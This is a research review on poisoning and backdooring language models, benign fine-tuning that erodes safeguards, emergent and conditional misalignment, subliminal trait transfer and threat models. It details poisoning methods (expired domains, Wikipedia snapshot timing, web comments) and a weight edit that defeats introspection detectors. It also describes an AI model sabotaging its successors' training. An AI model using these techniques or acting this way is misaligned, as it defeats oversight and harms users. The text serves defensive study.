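Earlier research usually described poison as a percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, reports experiments on models with up to 7 billion parameters, in which the attacker controlled up to 0.1% of the data. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% was always the same amount of poison. The experiments therefore could not show whether an attacker poisoning a larger dataset would need the same percentage or the same number of documents.

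The difference is large for a model with 13 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, it trains on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 260 million. The poisoned documents in the study by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so an attacker would have to place about 155,000 of them to reach 0.1%. If 250 documents are enough, the attacker needs only 420,000 tokens, or about one in every 620,000.

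| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Documents needed to reach 0.1% | About 7,000 | About 155,000 |
| Documents that sufficed in the experiment | 250 | 250 |
| Their share of the training tokens | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |

If attackers had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, they would need about 22 times as many documents for the larger model as for the smaller one, and only those with huge budgets might be able to poison the largest commercial models. If they need only a fixed number of documents, the work stays the same as models grow. Souly and colleagues note that it may even get easier, because a developer who collects more of the web gives attackers more places to plant documents.

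They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to the bookshop's situation. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight chatbot, to answer harmful requests that included the trigger and refuse those that did not. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. They also used OpenAI's public API to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The agency's saboteur might therefore need to poison fewer than a hundred of the bookshop's 20,000 conversations.

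The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs grows slowly with dataset size. For the Llama experiments, Souly and colleagues fitted the curve ASR ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β), where ASR is the attack success rate, n the dataset size and β the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 for an 80% success rate, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit their data too, so the exact figures are less reliable than the finding of slow growth.

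Training settings can matter more than the amount of clean data. When Souly and colleagues lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the parameters, the number of poisoned examples needed for the attack rose from 20 to 90.

Later experiments partly support the finding. *The 'Sure' Trap* also reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples, for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs intended to teach a model with 4 billion parameters to make a hidden tool call, an action such as running another program. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but no run with fewer than 750 succeeded, even when they made up almost half the data. Success became common only from about 1,000. The figure of 250 therefore applies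 to one simple behaviour, and more elaborate behaviours may require more poisoned examples.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports a case in which clean data helped the attacker. The backdoor was supposed to make a model answer in German when a prompt began with the user name Michael, but a model trained only on poisoned examples never did so. With the dataset fixed at 30,000 examples, German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned. The share of poisoned examples mattered here, but a defender who tried to dilute them with clean data could have strengthened the backdoor.

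### What the 250 documents did not do

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a complete attack on a chatbot. Such an attack would have to survive the training that follows pretraining, and theirs mostly didn't. In an appendix, they trained poisoned models further on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. About 100 such examples brought the success rate of the GPT-3.5 Turbo backdoor below 30%, and similar training reduced Pythia's almost to zero. The test favoured the defender, because the extra training targeted the behaviour that the attacker had planted, which a real developer would not know to do.

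Some writers have credited the study with more than it showed. Hu and colleagues list it among papers whose pretraining backdoors survive later training. Their own backdoor did survive clean later training in models of up to 4 billion parameters, though it was much weaker with only 2,500 poisoned documents. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), cites the study's 250 documents as enough to compromise the answers of "highly capable models". The study's models had at most 13 billion parameters and produced nonsense after one particular string.

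Souly and colleagues also leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data, and whether the pattern continues above 13 billion parameters. Their experiments are good evidence that a larger dataset alone does not protect a model, but weaker evidence about the chance that a stranger could sabotage a commercial chatbot.

### What it costs to reach the data

An attacker who needs 250 documents still has to get them into the dataset. Hundreds of earlier papers had assumed that attackers could alter training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how they would do it and what it would cost. Its attacker is relatively unskilled, has little money and knows only public information about the developer. Nicholas Carlini later worked on the 250-document study too.

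One method is to buy expired domains that a dataset lists. With an image dataset, the attacker can then supply different pictures to anyone who downloads it later. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000. New datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M had taken nearly a year to collect, and some of its domains had already expired when it came out in August 2022. On that day, anyone with $1,000 could have bought domains holding 0.1% of its images.

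Carlini and colleagues also tested whether such a cheap attack would work, by checking whether people still download the pictures and whether poisoned pictures affect a model. They bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests, returning only a "not found" message. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M with 1,000 images replaced, all from domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. The model then misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. Attempts to get a harmless picture flagged as unsuitable for work succeeded more than 90% of the time.

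The other method requires good timing rather than money. Developers who train on Wikipedia usually download a snapshot, which Wikipedia produces twice a month by copying its articles in a predictable order. An attacker could change an article shortly before Wikipedia copies it, and the snapshot would keep the change even if an editor reversed it an hour later. Carlini and colleagues made no edits, but estimated from past records that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the English articles. They acknowledge that Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on vandals would probably keep a real attacker well below that figure.

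Carlini and colleagues reported the flaws before publishing, and some of the maintainers responded. Six of the ten datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from each image that let a downloader check that nobody has changed it. Carlini and colleagues also added this check to the most popular download tool. But a strict check also rejects harmless changes, since websites often resize or re-encode images. Of the 3.3 million images in an older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly, so a strict check would discard the other 1.8 million. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

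Hashes don't help if the poison is already on the page when the developer first collects it. Graf and colleagues studied an attacker who leaves comments on other people's websites, and estimated how many of those comments would reach a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. About 72% of the comments they inserted into copies of those pages survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the data. Only about 6,500 of the pages tried would have a comment section. Graf and colleagues estimate that the attacker would have to try between 100,000 and 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automated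 software.

That estimate probably makes the attack look easier than it is. It uses the figure of 250 documents from Souly and colleagues, whose documents averaged 1,680 tokens and were largely gibberish. The comments averaged fewer than 40 words, and nobody has shown that 250 of those would plant a backdoor. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the gibberish, but about two-thirds of the false claims remained. For ethical reasons, they posted nothing on live websites, so they don't know how many comments a site's bot defences would have stopped.

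Carlini and colleagues knew of no real poisoning of a web-scale dataset. They searched two image collections for signs of their expired-domain attack, and the closest match was a speculator who had bought a domain and was showing advertisements on it. Since then, propagandists have begun publishing large amounts of web text that seems intended for language models. DFRLab found about 40,000 English-language pages from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. These pages push political claims and contain no known triggers, so they are a cruder form of poisoning than a backdoor.

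Text that gets into Common Crawl's archive won't necessarily get into a model. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, the opening of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about Ukrainian laboratories, and the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. The same test recovered nothing from another Russian site, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Common Crawl saved many pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, as blanks because they load their text with JavaScript, which its software doesn't run.

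## The alignment view: training changes behaviour beyond the data

Alignment researchers start by asking what disposition the training produced, meaning what the model tends to do across all the inputs it could receive, including those nobody has tested. An attacker who gets 250 documents into a training set and a bookshop that uploads 20,000 ordinary conversations both depend on what the model learns from their data.

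The training data alone does not determine this, because many models would fit the same examples equally well. Suppose the bookshop's file contains a few hundred conversations in which the bookseller names the murderer. A model could fit them by learning only to name murderers, or by learning to disregard what is good for the customer. The two models would behave alike on the file but differently almost everywhere else. Which one the bookshop gets depends on the starting model, the examples and the training procedure, not on who supplied the file or what they wanted.

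### What harmless data does to safeguards

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals for less than 20 cents. They also tested what happens when customers who mean no harm fine-tune a model. For this they used Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of everyday instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to discuss images. They trained for one pass through each dataset. Before and after training, they gave the model 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that Meta's or OpenAI's rules prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with the worst grade.

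| Model | Harmless dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

By comparison, fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to 91.8%. Harmless data weakened refusals less, and unevenly, with refusals about malware and fraud among the most affected. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the damage. Adding 500 examples of proper refusals to the Alpaca dataset lowered the harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, but adding 1,000 did no better.

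In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise on newer, small open-weight models from Meta and Mistral, running each job with five random seeds and saving 150 versions in all. Fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly made both models comply with substantially more harmful requests. The size of the increase depended partly on the seed. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model complied with between 73% and 82% of the requests, so if a study trains each model only once, a difference between them could easily be due to chance.

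Fraser and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning itself weakens the model's safeguards. They kept the questions from both datasets, had the Llama model write its own answers, and trained it on those. The model then complied with far fewer harmful requests than it did after training on the original answers. The safeguards had weakened mostly because the original answers were new to the model, even though they were harmless.

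*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest losses of safety. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, models went from almost no unsafe answers to as many as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. Earlier researchers had blamed a few unusual examples whose updates conflict with the safety training. Guo and colleagues found that random examples, and examples chosen for low conflict, did about as much damage as high-conflict examples.

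They then found that the model's internal signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer after fine-tuning, but that a stronger signal for complying overrode it near the output. This fits how easily they could repair the model. A few safety examples restored the refusals, and starting the model's answer with a refusal-style phrase cut the unsafe rate by 50% with no further training.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, propose that the risk depends on how far the training examples differ from what the model would already do, and not only on whether the content is harmful. Another example of answering a question changes little if the model would have answered it anyway, and ordinary harmless data did fairly modest damage in their tests. Training a model to answer harmless questions that it would at first have refused can do much more damage. The model also becomes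 more likely to answer harmful requests if it had refused many of the training questions and no superficial feature of the prompts sets those questions apart. The bookshop might cause this by accident if its model tends to refuse questions about murder and is trained on conversations in which a bookseller discusses murder freely.

"Fairly modest" is hard to reconcile with 85.7%. The studies used different models and data, and training settings probably explain some of the gap, given what Qi, Zeng and colleagues found about learning rates. How the data was selected may matter too. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models that process speech on specially selected harmless recordings raised the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87.12%.

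Fine-tuning doesn't always weaken safeguards. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares medical models with the general models they came from, and finds that the UltraMedical models became safer while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe. Fraser and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini complied with fewer harmful requests after they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's API. They suspect that OpenAI adds its own safety measures during or after the customer's training, which would be good for customers but make it hard for outsiders to tell what effect the customer's data had.

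### Emergent misalignment

In all these cases the model became more willing to do what users asked. In February 2025, another group reported a stranger change. A later version of their work appeared in *Nature* as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning. None of the requests mentioned security.

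As expected, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. But when asked ordinary questions that had nothing to do with programming, it also sometimes declared that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or gave dangerous advice. Another model judged 20% of its answers to eight selected questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, to be misaligned. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

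Control models trained on secure code did not change in this way, so learning to code was not the cause. Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure answers but rewrote the requests so that the user asked for flawed code, for example to teach a class. These models seemed fine as well. The researchers therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters, since an assistant that supplies flawed code on request is helping the user, not betraying their trust by hiding a flaw.

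This effect is distinct from the loss of refusals. As a further control, the researchers fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests. Those models complied but did not show the same broad misbehaviour, while the insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests. A provider that tests only for refusals could therefore pass a model that recommends violence in response to a harmless message, such as a customer saying he is bored.

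The journal version rules out some simple explanations, including that the effect results from the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Alibaba's Qwen that had not had this training, and it also gave misaligned answers when they put the questions inside a coding template. They advise caution about the exact rate, because in that setting a malicious answer can be hard to tell from insecure code. They also tested a Qwen model every ten steps during training. Its skill at the narrow task kept improving while its misalignment grew, so stopping training early is not a simple fix.

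Other groups have since produced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, with up to 40% of answers misaligned. Language models generated most of this training data. When one group used incorrect answers written by people, the fine-tuned models also gave misaligned answers, but they were often incoherent.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that most studies reuse a handful of questions and report a single misalignment rate, which depends on the judge and threshold and may count confused answers as malicious. Their benchmark has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, flattery and discrimination. It leaves out items on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of their 13 harmful datasets, they also trained a matching version of each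 model on the same prompts with good answers.

The twins barely changed, which is strong evidence that the bad answers caused the effect. Among eight open-weight models, some misbehaved at nearly the same overall rate but in quite different ways, so knowing that a model misbehaves 20% of the time is little help in predicting what it will do wrong.

### Why the broad solution may be the default

A model can fit the insecure-code data with a narrow rule, "write insecure code", or a broad one, closer to "act against the user". *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises evidence that the broad rule is more stable, has a lower training loss and has more influence on the model's predictions of pretraining text. Fine-tuning would then find the broad rule by default, even though the narrow one is enough to fit the data, and a developer who wanted only the narrow behaviour would have to steer training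 towards it.

This is plausible because pretraining text contains many malicious characters, and shifting a model towards one of them may take less change than teaching it a special rule about code. Some researchers report finding internal features for a "toxic persona" that become stronger during training on insecure code.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a persona. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how close the model's internal representation of each of 822 prompts was to its representation of the harmful training data. The closer a prompt was, the more malicious the answer tended to be after training. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the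 content reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. They also extracted an internal "misalignment direction" from a model trained on insecure code. Removing that direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made the second model worse.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier alignment. Erosion can't be the whole explanation, because the raw Qwen model had no such alignment to lose. The findings on distance fit more easily with a broad default, since they describe where the misbehaviour spreads, not why. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause contested, partly because each account rests on different models and data.

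### Remedies that leave the behaviour in place

To counter this misbehaviour, developers can dilute the bad data with good data, retrain the model on good data afterwards, or use inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look requested, so the model is less likely to learn to behave that way when the instruction is absent. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested all three remedies in *Conditional misalignment*. Each one worked on the standard questions, but the model still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the training data.

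To test the effect of diluting harmful data with ordinary data, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. It also behaved normally when a user claimed to be bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

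The effects were larger with the insecure code. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When it was told to format its answers as Python strings, 22.3% of them were misaligned. The misaligned answers were as varied as before and were not limited to code.

Retraining on 10,000 helpful conversations worked better, but about 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers were still misaligned under the same instruction, roughly ten times the rate without that instruction. This rate is low, though a company with millions of users might notice it.

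Inoculation prompting can make an unwanted behaviour depend on the prompt instead of removing it. In one experiment, a GPT-4.1 model trained on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography sometimes gave its name as Hitler. Dubiński and colleagues added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. Most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction, but nearly always did with it. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also triggered the behaviour at a substantial rate.

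The study also weakens one of the original controls. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code for teaching purposes still appeared aligned on the standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the prompt resembled a request from a teacher. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%. The apparent intent behind the training data may therefore determine which prompts trigger misbehaviour, as well as whether it occurs at all.

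These remedies do reduce misbehaviour overall, and Dubiński and colleagues don't advise developers to drop them. Anthropic has reported that inoculation prompting cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in a setting close to its real training, and has begun using it for Claude. Unlike in most of the experiments, the model in Claude's training learns from its own outputs and reasons in writing before answering. Dubiński and colleagues found that both features reduced conditional misbehaviour, but neither eliminated it in every model.

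### A backdoor that nobody inserted

Dubiński and colleagues write that conditional misalignment "resembles a backdoor, but one that is learned incidentally". The recipe model has a trigger and a hidden behaviour, and it passes ordinary tests. But it is hard to write a threat model for it, because nobody intended it to give harmful advice about boredom to users at sea. Without an intended behaviour, researchers have to choose their own definition of attack success rate. The trigger is also a loose family of cues rather than a secret phrase that an investigator could recover. Even an investigator who traced the poisonous recipes to their supplier might not guess that mentioning a fishing trip triggers the behaviour.

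An attacker also has a reason to pick a rare trigger, because a customer who typed it by chance would expose the backdoor. Nobody chooses an accidental trigger, so it may be something that customers mention every day.

Security researchers' threat models can cover part of this, because most software flaws are accidents and a threat model can describe someone who discovers and exploits one. A person who learned that the bookshop's chatbot gave malicious answers when someone mentioned fish would be an ordinary attacker. But a customer who wants a book about trout would get the same kind of answer without any hostile goal or special knowledge.

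### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the experiments described so far, a careful reader could have found the insecure code or the poison in the training data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which reading the data doesn't help. Cloud and colleagues told a small version of GPT-4.1 that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that was not a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a model that hadn't been told it loved owls had no comparable effect. Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning.

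They then had a GPT-4.1 model, misaligned by training on insecure code, generate numbers. They removed every answer containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a fresh GPT-4.1 on the rest. Almost 10% of the new model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1% for models trained on numbers from aligned models.

The effect also appeared with more realistic data, written solutions to school mathematics problems. Cloud and colleagues kept only solutions that reached the right answer and that a judge model rated harmless, which removed 56% of the misaligned teacher's solutions. About 8% of the student's answers were still misaligned, and some recommended murder.

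Traits passed reliably only between models with the same starting point. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could influence each other, apparently because OpenAI built them from the same initial model, but mismatched pairs generally could not. This suggests that the numbers do not contain a hidden message about owls, because such a message should have affected other models too. A model also did not pick up the preference when Cloud and colleagues put the numbers in its prompt instead of training it on them.

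A theorem in the paper suggests a mechanism. The teacher and student start with the same parameters, and the teacher takes one small training step Δ that lowers some loss L, such as a measure of how far it is from loving owls. The student then takes a small step to imitate the teacher's outputs on any inputs, even ones unrelated to owls. In the simplest case, the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. The difference between the outputs is about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the outputs change with the parameters. The student's step is then proportional to JᵀJΔ, and its inner product with the teacher's step is proportional to ‖JΔ‖², which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction and also lowers L, unless the two steps are at right angles. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, so the theorem helps explain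 the effect but doesn't predict its size.

Researchers dispute how general the effect is. Cloud and colleagues themselves found it less consistent in open-weight models, where preferences for some animals did not transfer. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters. The same paper notes that OpenAI does not disclose how its API fine-tunes models, which makes the strongest results hard to examine.

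If the effect holds up in practice, a provider cannot establish that a dataset is safe by inspecting its content alone. It also has to know which model wrote the data and how that model behaved. Suppose the bookshop's agency generated its 20,000 conversations with a chatbot that tended to reveal endings. The bookshop could delete every conversation that mentions an ending and still get a chatbot with the same tendency, provided that both chatbots were derived from the same original model. Nobody has shown this for customer-service conversations, but companies routinely train new models on the outputs of older ones, and the two often share an origin.

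Cloud and colleagues distinguish subliminal learning from data poisoning because subliminal learning has no specific target and doesn't require anyone to craft the examples. They add that an attacker might still use it to get a trait past a filter.

### No attacker, no price and no victim

A security reviewer could object that these results include no specified attacker, no estimate of what an attack would cost and no example of a deployed system that has hurt anyone. Researchers trained the models themselves, often on data designed to produce the effect, and then asked them questions chosen to reveal it. Betley and colleagues concede that their tests may not predict a model's ability to cause harm in practice. A model that stops refusing also does not necessarily become dangerous. For example, when Fraser and colleagues asked one of their Llama models for insults to use on a mother-in-law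 at Easter dinner, it did not refuse, but its answer was a gloomy remark about the economy.

Alignment researchers reply that a training process can fail without an attacker. Qi, Zeng and colleagues covered both cases in 2023. They wrote a threat model for people who fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards, and a separate account of well-meaning users. Their example of the second is a company that builds a chatbot for high-school students and trusts the original model's safety training too much. That company needs to know how often ordinary fine-tuning goes wrong and whether its own tests would catch the failure, rather than how much an attack costs.

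Some people in security already accept that training changes behaviour beyond the data. Fraser and colleagues, who did their work for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, presented their results at a workshop on language model security and put the word "attack" in inverted commas. Microsoft's security blog recommends safety tests alongside the usual capability tests whenever a team adapts a model.

The objection is stronger as a point about priorities. A bookshop with one engineer may reasonably worry about stolen passwords before the unexpected effects of fine-tuning, and the experiments don't show how often real customers end up with a badly misaligned model. But the lack of known victims is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who received bad advice from a fine-tuned chatbot would have little reason to suspect the training data.

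Qi, Zeng and colleagues warned that an attacker could also exploit this accidental damage deliberately, by finding and uploading the harmless datasets that cause the most of it. That attacker would fit into an ordinary threat model, but a filter that looks for harmful content would not flag the file.

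## Who the adversary is, what they control and who moves last

Judging a defence requires knowing whom it is supposed to stop. A filter on uploads, for example, does nothing to stop an attacker who has downloaded the model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which classifies attacks on language models, treats the attacker's origin and role as critical. It distinguishes outsiders who poison sources that an application draws on from supply-chain attackers who can reach the model's training data.

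Research on poisoning and fine-tuning needs a longer list of adversaries. The table has nine entries, including the case with no adversary. Its last column is a rough judgement about where most of the work on each comes from.

| Adversary | What they can touch | What they know | Who mostly studies them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web publisher | Text on public web pages | Public datasets and filters, but not which pages a developer will keep | Security |
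| Data contractor | Part of the fine-tuning or preference data | The task and their own examples, but usually not the training settings | Security |
| API customer | The uploaded file, and prompts to the finished model | The provider's prices and published rules, and the model's answers | Both |
| Downloader of weights | Every parameter, all later training and any filter | Everything the developer released | Both |
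| Seller of a tampered model | The weights, until delivery | The planted behaviour and any published detector | Security |
| Insider | Data, code, weights or tests, depending on the job | Internal defences and planned tests | Both |
| State | Potentially all of the above, through hacking, recruitment or mass publishing | Potentially as much as an insider | Both |
| Misaligned AI system | Whatever work its developer gives it | Whatever its training and tasks reveal, perhaps including the defences | Alignment |
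| Nobody | Nothing; the flaw comes from the choice of data or the training | Nothing | Alignment |

The web publisher has the least control. Graf and colleagues compare this attacker to the operator of a social botnet, who may run many accounts but can act only through a site's public pages. They also considered paying for automated advertisements on other people's websites, but found that the text crawlers save did not include the wording of the adverts, so that route is closed.

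A contractor bypasses the crawler and supplies examples directly to a later training stage, which Hu and colleagues point out ordinary web users cannot reach. The contractor's control is still limited. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), the attacker supplies a small part of the fine-tuning data but cannot change the model's design, the training process, the training settings or the prompts that people later type. The trigger in that study is the emotional style of a prompt, so an annoyed bookshop customer could presumably set it off by accident.

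Unlike the other entries, "state" describes an adversary's resources rather than its position. A government could flood the web with pages, recruit an employee or steal the weights, and each calls for a different defence. Security researchers worry about insiders for the usual reasons, and some alignment researchers worry that an insider could give a powerful model a secret loyalty.

A misaligned AI system would have unusually good access for an attacker. Anthropic explains on its Alignment Science Blog that existing Claude models help to develop later ones. They generate training data, write research code, monitor AI agents on the company's systems and assess the alignment of newly trained models. Anthropic warns that, in the worst case, a model could insert bugs or design flawed experiments that make the next generation less safe. To a security researcher, such a model would be an insider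 that both supplies the data and checks it. Some ordinary precautions against insiders still apply, such as having someone else review the work, but the threat of dismissal or prosecution probably wouldn't deter a model.

Some studies cover several adversaries. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) tested three scenarios, involving a customer who fine-tunes maliciously, a stranger who contaminates web data, and a company with imperfect data and no malicious actor. In the third, the company wants a politically balanced model for editing news, but its articles happen to lean one way. To imitate this, they had a model answer questions about Joe Biden as a Fox News personality would, and mixed a few of the answers into ordinary text from books. In each of their datasets, at most 2% of the 5,000 training examples were harmful or biased.

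When Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the moderation system disabled the versions trained on openly harmful answers. It did not block GPT-4o trained on the slanted news, even though that model's bias score came close to the maximum. OpenAI's checks therefore stopped a deliberate attack but missed data that was biased by accident, though the team later got harmful data past the checks by modifying it slightly.

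### The dispute over Introspection Adapters

The bookshop's provider could ask the model how the agency's file changed it, but models describe their own trained habits unreliably. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on to make such descriptions more accurate.

Researchers began with a base model M, usually Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and fine-tuned hundreds of copies, each with a known behaviour. One copy played down fire risks, for example, and another introduced errors only when asked to correct spelling. They then trained one adapter, A, across many copies at once, so that each copy described its own behaviour when asked. Let Δᵢ be the change that planted behaviour i, x a question about the model's habits and y a correct description. Training lowers the average of −log p(y | x) for the combined model M + Δᵢ + A. A second round trains the adapter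 to produce accurate descriptions rather than invented ones. To check a new fine-tuned version of M, the provider attaches A and asks the same kind of question.

Shenoy and colleagues tried this on nine models that answered harmful requests written in a cipher and otherwise behaved normally. They chose this attack because a provider who read the training data might notice nothing wrong. A separate program condensed the adapter's answers into five guesses for each model. One of the five was right in 57.8% of runs, and the adapter exposed seven of the nine models at least once in five runs. Its answers revealed that the models had stopped refusing, but never included any reference to the cipher.

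The method also raises false alarms. According to Shenoy and colleagues, the adapter tends to falsely report behaviours from its own training when a model has none of them, so a provider would need other evidence before accusing a customer.

*Defeating Introspection Adapters (and Why Threat Models Matter)* (Merrill and zekem, June 2026) reports that altering a model's weights without changing its outputs stopped the detector, an introspection adapter, from exposing the model's hidden behaviour. The paper considers a clinic that gets a ready-made model from a drug company and wants to know whether the company trained it to promote its own products. The drug company controls the weights until it hands them over.

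Merrill and zekem contacted Keshav Shenoy and learned that the inventors had a different scenario in mind, in which a customer gives training data to a provider, and the provider runs the training and then the detector. The customer has no access to the weights, so they cannot make the alteration that defeated the adapter.

Both groups can be right. An API customer can create only the models that the provider's training produces from datasets the provider accepts. A vendor can deliver any weights, including those of all the models a customer could create. The inventors' claim is about how often the adapter finds planted behaviour among the customer's models, while the critics claim that some set of weights exists on which it fails. These claims conflict only if a customer could produce those weights by choosing data, which Merrill and zekem did not claim.

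A detector that withstood every vendor would also withstand every customer, because a vendor can always deliver any model that a customer could create. But a detector that works against customers may still fail against vendors.

The claim "the detector is robust" was neither true nor false until someone stated the trust boundary. The detector's inventors trusted the weights up to the moment of the test, but its critics did not.

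Stating the boundary makes Shenoy and colleagues' claim meaningful but does not prove it. Two of the nine models escaped detection, and the test used a copy of an existing attack, so it doesn't show what a customer could do by designing data to fool the adapter. The critics also had good reason to try their own scenario, because Shenoy and colleagues released their adapters publicly. A firm checking a model from a stranger is an obvious user, and it could easily have taken the result on API attacks as reassurance about a vendor.

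A buyer has other options. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) examines changes made directly to a model's main weights, which leave no separate component to remove. A buyer can measure the differences against a trusted copy of the original or, without one, has to rely on other signs in the model's structure or behaviour. The differences alone are weak evidence of a backdoor, because honest fine-tuning changes the weights too. The buyer could also ask for the vendor's training data and repeat the fine-tuning on a clean copy, which would restore the inventors' conditions, but few vendors would probably agree to that.

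The word "robust" is still ambiguous. *WaXup* (2026) aims for "robust introspection" by improving the collection of fine-tuned models used to train such a detector. It is motivated by two concerns, that malicious edits may go undetected and that models may modify themselves or their successors. More varied training examples should help a detector handle unfamiliar models, but a vendor who has studied the detector is a harder test.

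### Why it helps to move second

The table leaves out timing, which can matter as much as access. Let u(a, d) be the attacker's chance of success when attack a meets defence d. If the attacker commits first and the defender can see the attack before responding, the best the attacker can achieve is

max over a of [ min over d of u(a, d) ].

If the defender commits first and the attacker responds, the attacker achieves

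min over d of [ max over a of u(a, d) ].

The first quantity can never exceed the second. Take any attack a′ and any defence d′. The lowest success rate of a′ against any defence is at most u(a′, d′), which is at most the highest success rate of any attack against d′. This holds for every pair, including the pair made up of each side's best opening move. So each side does at least as well by moving second as by moving first.

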